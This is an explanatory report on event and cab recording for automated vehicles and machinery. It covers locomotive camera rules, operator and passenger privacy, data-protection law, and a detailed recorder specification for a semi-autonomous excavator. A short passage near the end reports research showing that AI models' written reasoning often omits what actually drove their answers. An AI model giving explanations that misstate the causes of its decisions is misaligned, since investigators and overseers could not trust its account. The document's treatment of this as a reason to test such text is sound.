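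The inward camera must cover the controls and everywhere the crew normally sit or stand, and it must work in the dark, but it may not film the toilet. It must record at least five frames a second. The NTSB wanted ten because a slower camera can miss a flashing warning light. Crew members who disable a camera can lose their federal certification. The agency already knew of one engineer who covered the cameras in his cab but missed another near the back wall, which filmed him apparently playing a game on a personal device while his freight train was moving.

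The NTSB's best example of the value of recording is the Amtrak derailment in DuPont, Washington, on 18 December 2017. Video and sound from the cab helped investigators rule out phone use and brief conversations between the engineer and the conductor as causes. Without the recordings, crew distraction would have remained a possible cause. The Federal Railroad Administration replied that this was one accident and that it had found no specific evidence that sound would help in all of them. That standard is too high, since no recorder helps in every accident. Cost is a stronger objection. Amtrak estimated that new audio equipment would cost $23,349 per locomotive, although the agency thought it might cost as little as $6,000.

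The rule leaves out freight trains. The large freight railways had already agreed to fit about 20,500 inward-facing cameras, and the agency said it had investigated few, if any, freight accidents that destroyed footage investigators should have had. But footage can also be missing because the recorder kept too little. After a freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, the NTSB had 20 minutes of cab video instead of the 12 hours it recommends. An owner who voluntarily fits cameras to a fleet of autonomous trucks could easily have the same problem.

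Many trucking companies also point a camera at the driver, though no federal rule requires it. A typical system continually overwrites its footage and saves a short clip when the truck brakes hard or swerves. A supervisor may then review the clip with the driver. This is the closest existing practice to what an autonomous truck with a safety operator would need.

### Whether cameras make anyone safer

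The Federal Railroad Administration found no suitable estimate in the research literature of how well locomotive cameras prevent accidents, so it described the benefits of its rule only in words. It estimated the net cost at $40.2 million to $85.3 million over ten years, or $5.7 million to $12.1 million a year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the cameras would have to prevent roughly six to twelve deaths in ten years to cover that cost, not counting the value of preventing injuries and damage or of what investigators learn. The cameras could prevent that many deaths, because one passenger train can carry hundreds of people, but nobody has shown that they will.

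The agency expects most of the benefit to come from crews behaving better because a supervisor may check the footage at random. A good test of this would have to be large. Suppose a trucking company puts cameras in a randomly chosen half of its trucks, and the cameras prevent a fifth of crashes. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the trial would need to run until the trucks without cameras had about 350 crashes. If one truck in 20 crashes each year, a one-year trial would need about 7,000 trucks with cameras and 7,000 without.

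Smaller studies tend to count risky manoeuvres rather than crashes, because crashes are much rarer. The count often comes from the camera's own trigger, so drivers can lower it without driving more safely. If the fleet introduces coaching along with the cameras, researchers also can't tell which of the two helped.

The value of cab video to investigators would be easier to measure. For closed cases with cab video, a second team could write its conclusions from the other evidence, then watch the video and note how those conclusions changed. Even 50 cases would give a better idea of how often footage matters than DuPont alone.

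### Surveillance and discipline

The strongest objection from workers is that cameras could make the job more dangerous. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, a union, told the agency that crews under constant surveillance would put performing for the camera ahead of reacting to events. It also worried that if managers can search hours of footage for broken rules, they may lose interest in a confidential scheme that lets railway staff report close calls without fear of punishment. They could then discipline the person in the footage without fixing the underlying hazard.

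A safety operator could face the same pressure. Someone who knows that a manager may judge every glance could stare ahead when they should check a mirror. They might also hesitate to report nearly falling asleep.

The agency replied that railways had used cameras for years without any observable effect of this kind, and that it knew of no evidence of damage to the reporting scheme. The reply is only modestly reassuring because it does not describe a study that looked for either effect. The agency dismissed the objection because no harm had been measured, although it had accepted the cameras without a measured benefit.

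Its rule does give staff some protection. A passenger railway that uses cab footage to check whether staff follow the rules must choose whom to check at random, under a plan that the agency can reject, and must finish each check within 72 hours of the end of the shift. This makes it harder for a supervisor to search months of recordings of a union representative for a violation. Some railway unions welcomed the random selection, but the passenger railways' association called the 72-hour limit impractical.

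However, the ban on retaliation still allows a railway to discipline a driver whom it finds using a phone. Another union, SMART, read the law as forbidding railways to use the footage against an employee at all, but the agency disagreed. Hitachi, which supplies rail equipment, had asked the agency to restrict the recordings to training and accident investigations. For freight railways the agency only "expects" similar protections, although it can reject a railway's programme of checks if it finds the cameras are a tool for retaliation.

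Random checks can work without anyone watching continually. Suppose a safety operator watches television on 20 trips, and a manager reviews one trip in 20, chosen at random. The chance of reviewing at least one of those trips is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the manager reviews one trip in ten, the chance is about 88 percent. In Tempe, Uber recorded its operators all day but rarely checked the video at random, so the recording gave them little protection.

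A buffer that saves recordings only when triggered reduces surveillance further, because everything else is erased. Car makers and trucking companies already use such buffers. However, investigators can see only what a trigger caused the buffer to save. TRL's *Minimum Dataset Specification* recommends setting thresholds for situations that suggest a wider risk as well as for harm that has already happened. With cab video, each extra trigger also saves more footage of people who have done nothing wrong.

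### Passengers, leaks and public opinion

Passengers have a stronger claim to privacy than paid operators. A robotaxi's camera might film someone being sick, arguing with a partner or phoning a doctor. Passengers in a Level 4 vehicle are not supposed to control anything, so footage of them rarely helps establish who or what was driving. It can help if a passenger climbs into the front and grabs the wheel, but a seat sensor and a steering signal would detect most of these cases.

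Pattinson, Ten Holter and colleagues asked 317 people in the UK in 2022 what self-driving cars should record (*I can do anything with my AV data*, 2024). A recruitment company selected people from a wide range of ages and backgrounds and paid them to take part. They mostly rated statements from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

| What the car might record | Response |
|---|---|
| When and where the self-driving system was on | 89% in favour |
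| How cyclists, riders and other road users behave | 83% in favour |
| Whether occupants are awake, drunk or drugged | 72% in favour |
| Video of the interior | 56% against |
| Conversations in the car | 79% against |

The margin against interior video is thin. Sampling error alone is about five or six percentage points either way for a survey of this size, and Pattinson and colleagues say that a larger and more representative study is needed to confirm their findings. If everyone answered both questions about occupants, at least 28 percent of respondents wanted the car to record the occupants' condition but opposed interior video. A gaze or drowsiness estimate might satisfy them, although the survey did not test that compromise directly.

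Eighty percent of respondents would be unhappy in a car that could record conversations at any time, but 64 percent would accept one that did so only at their request. A button that saves the last few minutes, for a passenger who feels threatened or wants to report a near miss, would fit that preference. After an accident, most respondents wanted the police (87 percent), the lawyers of those involved (82 percent) and insurers (73 percent) to have all of the vehicle's data. Eighty-two percent opposed giving it to third parties for advertising.

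Pattinson and colleagues conclude that the public expects vehicles to record more than international rules require. The draft UN rules have since narrowed that gap by adding images but, judging by the published summaries, these are images of the road. Their survey also questioned people as road users and passengers, so it is weak evidence about what a safety operator should have to accept at work.

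Investigators want more data too. For *Responsible innovation; responsible data. A case study in autonomous driving* (2022), Ten Holter, Kunze and colleagues interviewed about 20 people, including police, insurers, cyclists, a former air accident investigator and a vehicle manufacturer. The manufacturer's demonstration convinced the researchers that the data vehicles currently record are far from useful for investigating accidents. The interviews also persuaded them that many policies overlook near misses, so they added a near miss to the scenarios they were testing in a simulator.

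The Responsible Technology Institute's *RoAD (Responsible AV Data)*, a summary of the project behind both studies, points out that even the compulsory recorders may hold too little data, or the wrong data, on collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. It also says that drivers and their lawyers may struggle to obtain the data that does exist. Ten Holter et al. (2024), in *What's missing from this picture?*, treat data collection, storage and access as sources of ethical and legal risk in their own right. More cab video would therefore do little to help an injured cyclist if the missing data is about the cyclist, or if only the company can open the file.

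The risk of leaks is a harder objection to answer than surveillance, because the harm can't be undone. Footage of a fatal crash may show the operator's last seconds, and their family has good reason to fear seeing it online. US law bars the NTSB and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) from publishing locomotive recordings from accidents they investigate, though they may release relevant transcripts or written descriptions. That ban doesn't cover a railway employee with a copy, so the 2023 rule also requires recordings to be secured against unauthorised viewing, copying, deletion and alteration. The FRA expects railways to use encryption or something equivalent.

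Wi-Tronix, a supplier of train monitoring equipment, suggested sealing audio so that only regulators and other officials could open it, and only after an emergency. The agency did not require audio at all, so its rule does not show whether sealing would work. Sealing could also suit cab video because it would protect operators from gossip, but if only the company had a key, it could keep the recordings from investigators.

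### When only the human is on film

A video of a safety operator looking at a phone is memorable and easy to understand, but the software's mistake may be recorded as a column of changing classifications that only an engineer can read. If a company films its operators and keeps little data from the software, investigations will tend to start with what the operator did wrong, even when an attentive operator could not have prevented the crash.

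One option is to record the software as fully as the person at the controls. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a proposal by Winfield and Jirotka for an "ethical black box", a robot's equivalent of a flight data recorder. It would save the robot's sequence of internal states before an accident so that an investigator could learn why it made a wrong decision. The proposal did not specify which states to save, how often, over what period or how to protect people's privacy.

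Researchers have since tried the device in staged accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a volunteer wore a powered frame that supports the upper body and acted out an accident. Other volunteers investigated by interviewing the wearer and witnesses and comparing their testimony with the frame's log. The exercise tried out a method of investigation. To find out whether a software record changes who gets blamed, researchers could show some mock jurors only the cab video and others the same video beside a plain timeline of what the software detected and did.

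The Tempe crash suggests that a full record may not be enough. Investigators had both the cab video and the sensor log, yet the courts punished only the operator. But without the log, hardly anyone outside Uber would have known about the software's mistakes. A company that films its operators should at least save the software's data for the same seconds, and should lose the right to rely on the film if it doesn't.

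### What data-protection law requires

In the UK and the EU, video of an identifiable person is personal data, and so is a log that links a named agent to each reply. A company needs a lawful basis to collect either. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Chapman, 2023), a report for the UK's Department for Transport, covers the options for automated vehicles.

Consent can work for passengers, if the company keeps a record of it, but not for pedestrians filmed by the outside cameras. It is also a poor basis for filming employees, who are hardly free to refuse if they might lose their jobs. A company will more often rely on legitimate interests. It must then show that the recording has a genuine purpose, such as safety, that it is necessary and proportionate, and that the purpose outweighs the effect on the people filmed. If a seat sensor would provide the information needed, it will be hard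 to argue that a camera was necessary.

The law also requires the company to tell people what it collects and why, to use the data only for compatible purposes, and to keep it no longer than necessary. Chapman recommends signs on the vehicle, a public contact for complaints, and a written privacy risk assessment that an outside auditor reviews at least once a year. A paragraph in the terms of service is not enough, since 62 percent of respondents in the Pattinson survey did not know that self-driving cars might record sound and video inside.

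Chapman recommends that operators state a clear purpose for keeping surveillance footage longer than 31 days and that regulators have safety data available for seven years. The general law sets neither period. A company can follow both recommendations by deleting routine cab footage within days and keeping only incident clips for years. Parliament amended the UK's data-protection law in 2025, so a company should check the current law before relying on a 2023 report.

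Health data have special protection, which may extend to an estimate that a driver is ill or has fallen asleep because of a medical condition. Biometric data are also specially protected if the system uses them to identify someone, for example by recognising an agent's face at login. Control-room recordings can cover two groups, since a saved screen shows people in the street and the log beside it shows how an employee responded to them. People in both groups generally have a right to ask for their own data. For an operator whose employer blames them for a crash, using that right may be the quickest way to see the video.

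American train crews have less protection. The Federal Railroad Administration holds that they have no expectation of privacy anywhere in a locomotive cab except the toilet, so it did not require signs about the cameras, although Amtrak, which was to do the filming, had recommended them.

### A choice for each arrangement

The decision to record depends mainly on whether a person could have been the operator and whether that person is at work. In the table, "basic signals" means seat and belt readings, the source of each command, and the software's record for the same period.

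| Arrangement | Record in every vehicle or at every desk | Video or sound of people | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private car with driver assistance or a Level 3 system | Basic signals and gaze estimates | A few still images around a crash; no sound | No use for advertising; the driver can get a copy |
| Robotaxi with passengers | Basic signals and door sensors | A live view for emergencies, saved only after a crash or at a passenger's request; sound only during calls for help | Clear signs; early deletion of anything nobody needs |
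| Truck with a safety operator | Basic signals, gaze estimates and the alerts they trigger | Continuous video of the operating position for the length of a shift, then overwritten; no sound | Random checks soon after the shift; no searching for one person's mistakes |
| Empty cab | Basic signals and door sensors, with regular entries to show that the sensors work | None, unless a sensor detects somebody inside | Notice to maintenance staff |
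| Remote desk | The agent's screen, prompts, replies and commands, with a code for the agent | None for remote assistance; for remote driving, video of the hands and gaze estimates, saved on a trigger | Separate access to the list that links codes to names |

The case for video is strongest for safety operators. Their whole job is to watch, a lapse can kill people outside the truck, and in Tempe a camera provided the main evidence of what the operator was doing. Footage can also help operators by showing that they were alert and that the software gave them half a second to react. The case for filming is much weaker if the company won't check the footage at random, or won't save the software's data with it.

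Deciding whether to record is harder for private cars, because their drivers cause most of the disputes about who was in control, but people also have the best reason to expect privacy there. Still images are a compromise, though they will sometimes miss the important moment. For remote agents, it is usually better to record the screen than the face. A screen recording would show whether the agent in Michigan had a clear picture of the bus, in which case the company has a training problem, or a blurred one, in which case it has an engineering problem.

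## Specifying the recorder

Once a company has decided whether to film people, it can specify exactly what its recorder must save. For example, suppose a contractor is buying a 20-tonne excavator to dig drainage trenches on a building site. Software does most of the digging, but the excavator still has a cab with a seat and levers, and a remote driver can take over from a desk in another town. Pipe layers work on foot within a few metres of the bucket.

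The recorder rules for road vehicles don't cover this machine, so the contractor has to put whatever it wants to know after an accident into the purchase contract. A sensible way to start is to imagine the accident. One morning the excavator's upper body swings left, and the bucket slowly pushes a pipe layer against a stack of pipes and cracks two of his ribs. It could have happened in at least five ways:

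- The software did not detect him.
- The software detected him but planned a swing that passed too close.
- The remote driver swung the bucket while looking at a frozen picture.
- A mechanic who had climbed into the cab knocked a lever.
- The software commanded a stop, but a hydraulic valve stuck open.

Each calls for a different remedy, so the recorder is adequate only if each would leave a different record.

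### Signals

The software, the remote desk and the levers in the cab can each command a swing, and a control selector passes one of those commands to the hydraulics. The recorder should save all three inputs with their source and time, as well as the command that the selector passed on. If it saved only the command passed on, the record would not show whether a mechanic using the levers or the remote driver had commanded the swing.

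The selected command sets an electric current, the current opens a valve, and oil pressure turns the upper body while a sensor measures its angle. If the current drops to zero but the pressure stays high, the valve has probably stuck. If both drop and the upper body keeps turning for another half-second, momentum is the more likely cause. For road vehicles, Chen and Hynd asked collision investigators to sort the available data into "must haves" and "nice to haves", then checked whether the chosen data could reveal a mismatch between the action planned by the automated driving system (ADS) and what the vehicle did. The contractor could do the same with its own safety staff in an afternoon.

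To record nearby people and objects, the contractor can draw on Chapman's minimum dataset for low-speed automated vehicles, which includes the position, speed, direction and type of objects within 50 metres. The idea comes from ships, whose recorders store the positions and courses of nearby vessels. These data take far less memory than video.

An excavator's recorder should rank people by their distance from the nearest part of the machine that can move. Chapman would instead keep the objects with the lowest time to collision, which is the gap between two things divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a pipe layer stands behind an excavator while both are still, the gap isn't closing, so his time to collision is infinite and the recorder could leave him out, even though he is in danger as soon as the machine reverses.

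A list of objects also contains only what the software detected, so only images or a separate sensor can show that it missed somebody. Chapman notes that camera-based recognition is less reliable within about two metres, where a pipe layer often works.

The remaining signals are simpler:

- Sensor health: an entry every second for each sensor, with separate codes for "working", "blocked" and "failed". Mud on a lens is an everyday event on a building site.
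- Cab occupancy: the seat switch, the door switch and the safety lever that disables the hydraulics. A cab camera runs only if one of these suggests that somebody is inside.
- Remote requests: the software's question, the reply, any driving commands, and the picture as it appeared on the desk's screen after compression.
- Versions: the software, the site map, the size of the exclusion zone and the working instructions. The map may change every day as the trench gets longer.

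The recorder should save two times for each picture on the remote screen, when the camera took it and when the screen displayed it. If the link freezes, the display time keeps advancing while the capture time stays the same. The desk and the excavator must also share a clock. If their clocks differ by half a second, the record can show a command arriving before the remote driver sent it. According to Chapman, German law already requires the keeper of an autonomous road vehicle to store external commands, along with the delay and bandwidth of the connection.

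### Sampling rate

An excavator whose upper body turns six times a minute rotates 36 degrees a second. A bucket eight metres from the centre of rotation then moves at about 5 metres per second. If a signal lasts d seconds and the recorder takes a reading every T seconds, the chance that at least one reading falls within the signal is d/T, or 100 percent if d is longer than T.

| Event | Two readings a second | Ten readings a second |
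|---|---|---|
| Distance the bucket moves between readings | 2.5 metres | 0.5 metres |
| Someone knocks a lever for 0.2 seconds | 40% chance of a reading | Always at least one |
| The software loses sight of a person for 0.3 seconds | 60% | Always at least one |
| A contact raises the oil pressure for 0.05 seconds | 10% | 50% |

At two readings a second, the mechanic's elbow would more often than not leave no trace. Even ten may miss a short contact.

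The UN working group on recorders had a similar argument over the next revision of the rules for event data recorders (EDRs). Regulators wanted ten readings a second for accident reconstruction, and industry objected to the burden of implementing it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group chose ten readings a second over two in March 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* lists the revision as due in March 2027.

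Recording every signal at the same rate wastes memory on signals that rarely change. Aircraft recorders avoid this by saving each value at least twice a second and switching to faster bursts when values change sharply. Chapman recommends the same technique for low-speed vehicles. For commands, saving every change with its exact time is better still, because no command can then be missed between readings.

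Chapman's dataset samples the positions of objects ten times a second but their types only twice. The crash in Tempe is a reason to sample types more often. Uber's software alternated between two classifications of the pedestrian for 1.1 seconds. Two readings a second would have sampled that period two or three times and might have shown the same classification each time, in which case an investigator would have missed one of the main faults in the software.

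The excavator should therefore save motion and detected objects ten times a second, commands whenever they change, and oil pressure and acceleration 500 times a second for a few seconds around a suspected contact.

### Why a slow contact leaves no trigger

Airbags can't trigger this recorder, because excavators don't have any. Many recorders also use a sudden change of speed, but a person weighs too little to change the speed of a heavy machine. If a machine of mass M moving at speed v hits a person of mass m, who then moves along with it, the machine slows by

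Δv = v × m / (M + m).

When a 20,000-kilogram excavator reverses at 1 metre per second into someone who weighs 80 kilograms, it slows by 0.004 metres per second.

SAE International's standard for data loggers in automated vehicles, J3197, includes a trigger for a velocity change of 0.5 mph (0.22 metres per second) within 20 milliseconds. Hitting the pedestrian in this example would cause about 1/56 of that change. Chapman calculates that the trigger corresponds to 1.13 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, and warns that it could fail to register even fatal accidents. He suggests 0.5 g for low-speed vehicles and 0.3 g for near misses. Even 0.3 g for 20 milliseconds is a change of about 0.06 metres per second, about 15 times what the pedestrian would cause. A trigger sensitive enough to register the pedestrian would also activate whenever the bucket hit a stone.

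J3197 also accepts a signal from a pedestrian-impact sensor. In some cars, this is an air-filled tube beneath the body panels that registers a collision when squeezed. The contractor could put similar contact strips on the excavator's tracks and rear counterweight. They would not be useful on the bucket because it touches soil all day.

Makers of heavy road vehicles have a related problem. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a paper by the associations of carmakers and parts suppliers, describes three existing triggers as unreliable signs of a crash: the vehicle's last stop, the activation of a safety system, and sudden deceleration. The only workable alternative it identifies is an optional trigger from the airbag system or a new independent one, alongside a collision that the vehicle detects itself. An excavator stops hundreds of times a shift,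 so its last stop would be an even less reliable trigger than a truck's.

The recorder will therefore need a trigger based on how close the bucket comes to people. That means saving near misses as well, which the UN group has been debating.

### The dispute over near misses

TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Road Incident Taxonomy* treats a light contact that nobody reports to the police as the mildest of five levels of collision. It puts near-collisions and "proximity conflicts" in separate categories. These categories are useful for counting events, but a recorder needs a numerical rule it can apply within a fraction of a second.

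Time to collision is the obvious candidate for a recording trigger, and the European Commission has pressed for it. GlobalAutoRegs lists the papers. The British government submitted one on near misses and proximity conflicts in January 2025. That September, the Commission and fka, a German vehicle research company, analysed scenarios using a "Euclidean" time to collision, presumably based on the straight-line distance between two objects. OICA and CLEPA submitted their position on 31 October and amendments on 5 November, the same day the Commission proposed a formal trigger. The Commission submitted two more papers on 2 December, one of them on a "predicted" time to collision. SAE also sent comments on the thresholds.

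If a recorder's threshold is too low, harmless events can crowd out serious ones. Industry groups have objected to low thresholds in related disputes. OICA and CLEPA say that a trigger for sudden deceleration is too sensitive if a heavy vehicle has to keep the data for several months. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the US, made a similar complaint about the incidents that manufacturers would have to report to the authorities under the UN rules. It said that a threshold of "medical attention" could include someone who gets a bandage at a pharmacy.

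The working group, OICA and CLEPA share some common ground. For ordinary EDRs, the working group has proposed new triggers and data for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160*. In mid-2026, OICA and CLEPA included automatic emergency braking for pedestrians and bicycles among the triggers in their own proposals, with the time to collision recorded in steps of 0.1 seconds, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a trigger should cause fewer false alarms, because the vehicle must already have treated the situation as an emergency. However, the recorder saves nothing under this trigger if the software misreads the scene and does not brake.

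At its March 2026 meeting, the group left near misses for a second phase of work and noted that it still had to clarify what they are and how recording them would affect safety. It put the documents for that phase on the agenda of its Berlin meeting on 6 to 8 October.

The contractor can decide what triggers the excavator's recorder without waiting for the UN. Chapman cites research that supports a threshold of 1.5 to 1.6 seconds for junctions, but an excavator's bucket at full swing covers 7.5 metres in 1.5 seconds. The same threshold would therefore trigger the recorder on nearly every swing in the general direction of a worker, including swings that the software planned to end well short of them. A better trigger compares each person's position with the bucket's planned path over the next 1.5 seconds. A second condition, that somebody is within a metre of a moving part, covers a person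 beside the machine as it starts to move.

Both conditions depend on something detecting the person. If the main software does this, the recorder will miss anyone the software misses. The contractor should therefore feed the trigger from a separate sensor, such as a simple radar or the tags that workers wear. Another solution comes from aircraft recorders, which have a button that lets the pilot mark an unusual event. On the building site, the foreman, the remote driver and the pipe layers should each have a button. The pipe layers are likely to know about a near miss before anyone else.

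### Buffer and retention

Video takes up most of the memory. Its size in megabytes is the number of cameras, times the megabits per second from each camera, times the seconds recorded, divided by eight. Two megabits per second is enough for a fairly clear compressed picture. The table assumes that 500 other signals each take four bytes per reading, and that an unprocessed image has about two million pixels of three bytes each.

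| Data | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One camera, 14 seconds | 2 × 14 ÷ 8 | 3.5 MB |
| Four cameras, 12 hours | 4 × 2 × 43,200 ÷ 8 | 43 GB |
| The remote screen, 12 hours | 2 × 43,200 ÷ 8 | 11 GB |
| 500 signals, ten times a second, 12 hours | 500 × 10 × 4 bytes × 43,200 | 0.9 GB |
| One near miss: all five video streams, 60 seconds | 5 × 2 × 60 ÷ 8 | 75 MB |
| Unprocessed images: four cameras, ten a second, 30 seconds | 4 × 10 × 30 × 6.2 MB | 7.5 GB |

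The first row covers the 14 seconds for which the draft UN rules require images, and each camera's images for that period take up about as much storage as a photograph. A whole shift from four cameras fits on a cheap memory card. The contractor can therefore save video continuously for 12 hours and use triggers only to decide what to keep for longer. This makes it much less important to set the trigger threshold exactly right. If the bucket brushes a pipe layer's shoulder without setting off a trigger, the pipe layer can tell the foreman at lunch, and the foreman can still save the video.

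False alarms also take up little storage space. Forty near misses a shift would take up 3 gigabytes. But reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than three hours, so the site should review all the contacts and a random sample of the rest.

Unprocessed images are worth keeping because compression discards detail that the software had when it made its decision, but they are harder to store than ordinary video. Four cameras produce about 250 megabytes of them a second, or nearly 11 terabytes in a shift. The recorder can hold the last 20 seconds in working memory, which takes 5 gigabytes, and save them to the drive, along with the next 10 seconds, only after a contact, an emergency stop or a press of a button. If a near miss involves no emergency stop and nobody presses the button, a worker who reports it later will have ordinary video to support his account but no unprocessed images.

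The contractor might keep 12 hours of video, 30 days of the other signals, 1,000 near misses and 20 serious events. This takes just over 300 gigabytes and fits on a 512-gigabyte drive. When space runs out, the recorder should delete the oldest near miss first, and it should keep each serious event until a named person releases it. The recorder also needs enough backup power to finish writing if someone cuts the main supply. Chapman's dataset includes a field that shows whether the recorder saved the complete file, so that nobody mistakes an incomplete record for a few seconds in which nothing happened.

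### Saving a decision so that someone can replay it

If the record shows that the software commanded the swing, the contractor will want to know why. The reason is hard to find if the software learned from examples. A neural network turns images into detections or commands using millions or billions of numbers set during training, and its program contains no rule about pipe layers. Often the best an investigator can do is run the same decision again.

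For that, the recorder has to save everything that went into the decision:

- the images and other readings that the software actually processed, in order, since a busy computer may skip some
- the software's memory of earlier moments, such as a person who has just walked behind a pile of soil
- the intermediate results, including each detected person and how confident the software was
- the possible swings it considered, their scores and the one it chose
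- the exact version of the network and its settings
- the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of "random" choices in software that tries out different plans

Some systems go directly from images to commands and may have no list of detected people to save. The Commission raised these "end-to-end" systems with the UN group in March 2025. For an excavator that uses one, the inputs and the network itself are the most important part of the record.

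With this material, an engineer can feed the saved inputs to the same version of the software, check whether it produces the same swing, and then change one input at a time. If the software stops the bucket once the mud is digitally removed from the image, the mud probably caused the failure. If the software still swings the bucket with the pipe layer edited into full view, the fault more likely lies in how it recognises people or plans around them.

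Replay can still give a different answer from the original, partly because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation can change the rounding. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 10,000,000,000,000,000 and then subtracting 10,000,000,000,000,000 gives 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, the answer is 1. Graphics processors split a sum among thousands of small units and can combine the results in a different order on each run. The differences are normally tiny, but if the software treats a shape as a person above a confidence of 0.5, a change from 0.501 to 0.499 can stop it from detecting the person.

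The timing of messages, a different model of processor or a new software driver can also change the result. The engineer should replay the decision many times on the same type of computer and report how often the swing recurs. If it recurs in 97 of 100 replays, the explanation is probably sound. If it recurs in 40, the software was close enough to a different decision that small variations could change the outcome.

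A replay soon becomes unreliable once the software's commands differ from those in the recording. If the software commands the bucket to stop, the next recorded images still show it swinging, so the software is reacting to a scene that its command would have changed. To find out what would have happened next, the engineer needs a simulation, which relies on assumptions about how the soil, the machine and the pipe layer would have moved.

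### Written reasoning

Some newer driving models produce a short explanation with each planned movement. An excavator's software might output "worker left of trench, reducing swing". After an accident, this text would be the easiest part of the record to read, and the contractor should save it with the time the software produced it. But the text is another output of the network, and it may not describe what caused the movement.

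Recent experiments give reason for caution about relying on a model's written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave two language models questions containing hints about the answers. When a hint had changed the answer, one model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time and the other 39 percent. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) examined driving models that write their reasoning before they plan a path. Removing the reasoning had little effect on the quality of the plans, while removing information about the vehicle's own motion and route made them much worse.

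Quiz questions differ greatly from digging, and the driving experiments covered only certain models and training methods. The text may still be right in some cases, and it can suggest what to test. If the excavator stopped and the text gave a worker as the reason, the engineer can remove the worker from the images and replay the decision. If the machine still stops, something else was enough to stop it.

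Text that shows a mistake by the software needs the same test. If the software wrote "no people nearby" just before the bucket hit the pipe layer, a reader will naturally conclude that it never detected him. But the saved detections might show that it identified him correctly and failed to plan around him.

### Published designs

No published design covers this whole machine, but several have parts worth using. Chapman's dataset is the most useful on triggers. Besides contact with a person, it lists an emergency manoeuvre, a failed sensor, a remote override, a door that opens while the vehicle is moving, and a departure from the conditions the vehicle can handle. The dataset is for road vehicles that travel at up to 20 mph, so it does not cover a moving arm.

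SAE's J3197 logger saves four images a second for the five seconds before a trigger and marks them with the position and path of each object the software identified, so an investigator can compare these objects with what was in front of the vehicle. Chapman criticizes the logger for not recording when the automation turned on or off. That would be a serious omission for an excavator with three possible operators.

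The ethical black box is closer to what the contractor needs because it is meant for robots. Since the original proposal, Winfield and colleagues have written a draft standard for social robots, which interact with people in places such as homes and hospitals. The draft covers sensor data, the robot's actuators (the parts that move it) and its control decisions. The contractor would have to extend it to cover the remote desk.

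IEEE 1616.1 deals with data storage for automated driving, so it is a natural reference for the names and formats of signals that excavators and trucks have in common. IEEE 7001 covers autonomous systems generally and sets levels of transparency, starting from zero, for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. The contract would still need a list of signals, but it could also name a level for investigators and require the manufacturer to show how the excavator meets it.

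### The completed specification

| Item | What the recorder saves | How often | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Inputs from the software, desk and cab levers; the one selected | At every change | 30 days |
| Motion | Valve currents, oil pressure, joint angles, track speed | 10 a second; pressure and acceleration 500 a second around a contact | 30 days; faster data with the event |
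| People and objects | Position, speed, type, confidence, distance from the nearest moving part | 10 a second | 30 days |
| Sensor health | Working, blocked or failed | Every second and at every change | 30 days |
| Cab | Seat, door and safety lever; images if somebody is inside | At every change | 30 days; images 12 hours |
| Remote desk | Requests, replies, a code for the person, the screen as displayed, both picture times | At every change; continuous video | 30 days; video 12 hours |
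| Outside video | Four compressed streams | Continuous | 12 hours |
| Software decision | Plans, scores, memory, random seed, any written reasoning | At every decision | With a saved event |
| Unprocessed images | Everything the software received from the cameras | 10 a second, from 20 seconds before to 10 seconds after | With a serious event |
| Versions | Software, network, site map, zone settings, instructions | At every start and every change | Life of the machine |

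A serious event is a contact, an emergency stop or a press of one of the buttons. A near miss occurs when a person is within 1.5 seconds of the bucket along its planned path, or within a metre of a moving part. For both, the recorder protects everything except unprocessed images from 30 seconds before the event to 30 seconds after. It protects unprocessed images only for serious events, and over a shorter window.

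### The acceptance test

A specification that looks complete can still fail if a signal is mislabelled or two clocks are out of sync. Before paying, the contractor should stage events with known causes and test whether an outsider can identify those causes from the record.

The test needs a padded dummy, a closed site and someone to keep a sealed list of what really happened. The staff stage each of the five accounts of the pipe layer's accident several times, in random order. They cover a camera so the software can't detect the dummy, set the software's zone too small, freeze the remote driver's picture, knock a lever in the cab, or hold a valve open after a stop command. They also stage some swings where nothing goes wrong. In a few runs they unplug the seat switch or cut the main power halfway through. Some of the contacts should be as gentle as the machine can manage, because a trigger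 is most likely to miss those.

The outsider should have no connection with the manufacturer and no help from it beyond the written description of the data format. For each run, they get only the drive and must answer the five audit questions: who had control, what that operator could perceive, what they commanded, what the machine did and which versions applied. They may answer "cannot tell", which is a failure of the recorder but a less dangerous one than a confident wrong answer.

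If the outsider gets 10 out of 10 runs right, the true error rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That upper limit falls to about 10 percent after 30 correct runs and about 5 percent after 60. Thirty runs is probably a reasonable minimum for a machine that works next to people, and a careful crew could stage them in two or three days.

The outsider's mistakes usually show which signal is missing. If the outsider blames the remote driver for a frozen picture, the recorder is probably not saving both picture times, or the desk's clock is wrong. If they blame the software for a stuck valve, they need the valve current or the oil pressure. The manufacturer fixes the fault, and the staff repeat the events that the outsider confused. The staff should run a shorter version of the test after every major software update, because an update can stop a signal from reaching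 the recorder without affecting how the excavator digs.

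## Keeping the record intact and obtaining it

A recorder that passes its acceptance test can capture the right data, but the data must also survive the accident, stay unaltered for months or years, and reach an auditor who often has no connection to the company that holds them.

### Surviving the accident

Data are most vulnerable before the recorder copies them to permanent memory. An amendment to the UN rule on event data recorders (EDRs), summarised by GlobalAutoRegs in March 2026, allows the recorder to delay copying in some cases. Permanent memory wears out with use, so a vehicle that stops often can keep data on certain stops in working memory until another trigger occurs or someone turns off the master switch. If a fire cuts the power before then, the recorder loses those data.

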